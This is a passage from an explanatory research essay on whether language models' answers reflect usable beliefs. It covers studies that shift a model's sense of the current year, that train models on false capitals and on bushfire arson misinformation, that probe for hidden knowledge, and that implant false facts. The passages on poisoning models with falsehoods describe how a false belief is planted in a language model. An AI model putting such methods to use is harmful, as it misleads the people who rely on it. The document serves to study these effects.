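A small model, OLMo2-1B, was trained to use instructions giving the current year, then told that it was some year between 1900 and 2250. It stated the new year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years tested. The year implied by its verbs matched the new year in only six cases (1.7%). This implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so even those six matches probably reflect years that were already close to the model's default.

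Retraining the model and editing its parameters directly didn't move both answers either. The table shows what happened when the target year was 2223.

| Change to the model | Year it stated | Year its verbs implied |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction giving the year | 2223 | 2023 |
| Training on text with all years shifted | 2223 | 2022 |
| Editing parameters to change the stated year | 2223 | 2020 |
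| Editing parameters to change the verbs | 2022 | 2223 |

The result isn't universal. Among nine other models that received only an instruction, Qwen3.5-27B stated the year correctly every time, and its verbs matched the target in 53.3% of cases. Gemma3-4B did better with its verbs (39.9%) than with its statements (23.1%).

An instruction to suppose that it is 1988 also differs from a fact learned in training, and the current year is an unusual fact because it affects the verbs in nearly every text. Training on shifted years moved the implied year to 2040 for a target of 2041 and to 2050 for a target of 2058, but left it close to 2020 for targets in the past or as distant as 2223.

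The model's choice of verb tense seems to follow how common each tense is in its training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of that text, and the counts closely matched the model's probabilities. In the related OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction in the internal numbers that controlled the tense, but no consistent mechanism for the stated year.

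In the Rome example, if a model's answers to several questions about 476 agree, that doesn't show that the answers are linked. The model could have learned from the same texts to complete "Rome fell in" and to write about the sixth century as a time after the western empire, without linking the two. A better test would change the date the model gives in one kind of sentence, by further training or by editing the model, and check whether its other statements about the period also change.

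### Choices that depend on the fact

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts what happens when something depends on the fact. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and used their answers in a guessing game:

1. A board shows eight capital cities, including the true capital and the false one.
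2. The model, which doesn't see the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
3. A fixed rule chooses the city that best fits the seven answers. The rule can correct for one wrong answer.

The rule never changes, so any change in the choice must come from the model's answers. Control models received the same training with the true capitals.

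The models trained on falsehoods preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons, but their answers in the game led to it in only 2.7–21.3% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but its answers in the game led to the true one on 88.4% of the boards. The training had changed what the model said when asked for the capital without changing much of what it relied on in the game.

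Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one small model by training it further on the true capitals. Afterwards it preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, so by that standard it had recovered. But it found the right city on only 10.8% of the boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A control model that had never been trained on the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

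Only 25 of the 825 boards ended with the false capital, so the choices don't support the idea that the model still believed the falsehood. The model answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others, so its answers were almost unrelated to the correct ones. It still had the sentence about the capital but could no longer use the fact in this kind of question.

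If restoring a date is like answering the direct question, the model could return 476 every time and still be unable to answer whether a given emperor ruled before or after Rome fell. The restoration would then be evidence that the model stores the date, but not that it has a belief it can use.

The collapse may be specific to this experiment. It occurred in three runs, all of which replaced the true statements with false ones. When Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements alongside the true ones, the repaired model preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons and found the right city on 82.7% of the boards. That mixture is probably closer to ordinary training text, in which errors and corrections appear together. Similar repairs to Llama and Gemma models made them play worse even when they had never been trained on the falsehoods, so the extra training can do harm on its own.

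Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment concerns a number, so it is a closer parallel to a date. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts and asked how many people police had charged. The number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 out of 48 early in training to 3 late in training. Of those 22 early replies, 15 later changed to 133.

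A simple rule then compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, and the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text also drifted towards high numbers, so the posts don't explain the whole rise. But a wrong number can clearly disappear without being corrected, and DiffuTruth's score can't distinguish the two outcomes either.

### Reading the answer inside the model

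All these tests rely on what a model writes or on the probabilities of its words. A model might also contain information that doesn't reach its output. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

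The score can come from outside or inside the model. An external score uses only the probabilities of words, such as the probability that the model would write the answer. An internal score comes from a probe that estimates whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

They tested three open models on about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a particular book or married a particular person. They trained the probe on separate questions. For each test question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. K was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the internal score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

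For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The model's chance of writing one of these answers on any given attempt was probably well below 1%.

This strengthens the earlier evidence that a prior can hide a correct answer, because here the model must have stored the fact rather than found it in the prompt. It is less clear whether such hidden information counts as belief. If it never affects what the model writes, it fails the standard of use, however accurately a probe can read it.

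A probe classifies supplied answers, so it measures something closer to recognition than to recall. Its success also depends on the wording of the text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 2,000 probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models, then altered the statements by adding typing errors, changing the word order, negating them, or translating them into French or Spanish.

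The probes for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. Haller and colleagues found that the AUROC fell as the altered text became less like ordinary training text, which they measured by perplexity. It fell for every model and dataset they tried, and even for questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form.

Earlier studies had found that probes trained on one set of statements often fail on another, so the original probes might have done worse on the altered statements only because they hadn't been trained on them. Haller and colleagues ruled this out by training new probes on the altered statements. These also did worse, so the models' internal numbers must have separated true from false less clearly. Some loss is unsurprising, because a typing error in a name can remove the information needed to judge the claim. But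 missing words can't explain any loss that follows a change of word order, since all the words are still there.

This could be a problem for a method that adds noise to a sentence before testing it. If whatever separates true claims from false ones works best on familiar wording, heavy noise could weaken it just when the model has to choose a date. But the ten models were ordinary next-word models, and a denoiser sees damaged text throughout its training, so noise might affect its internal numbers less. Repeating the experiment on a denoiser at several noise levels would test this.

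Facts held up less well in some subjects, including history, than in others, such as marketing and sociology. The amount of training text on a subject didn't explain these differences, so training a model on more text about Rome wouldn't necessarily make its knowledge of Rome more stable.

### Falsehoods that pass the tests

If a model passed every test in this section with 476, that would be good evidence that it believes the date, but it would not show that the date is true, because models can also be consistent about falsehoods. Davidson and colleagues' models learned both to produce and to confirm a cure for Blue Striped Axzazari, a disease that doesn't exist. After van Adrichem and colleagues edited OLMo2-1B, it consistently used verb tenses as if the current year were 2223.

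The guessing game, in which Berlin won so few boards, is probably not an exception, because those models had earlier been trained on text that gave Paris as the capital of France, and the new sentences changed little else. A model whose training text had always placed the French government in Berlin, with consistent maps, treaties and train journeys, would presumably have chosen Berlin in the game too, just as the misinformed twin dates the fall of Rome to 410.

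In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted. They give the model tasks that depend on the claim and examine how it responds when someone challenges the claim. These are reasonable tests of belief because they work the same way for true and false claims. But this also means that if a false claim passes, the tests are detecting belief rather than truth.
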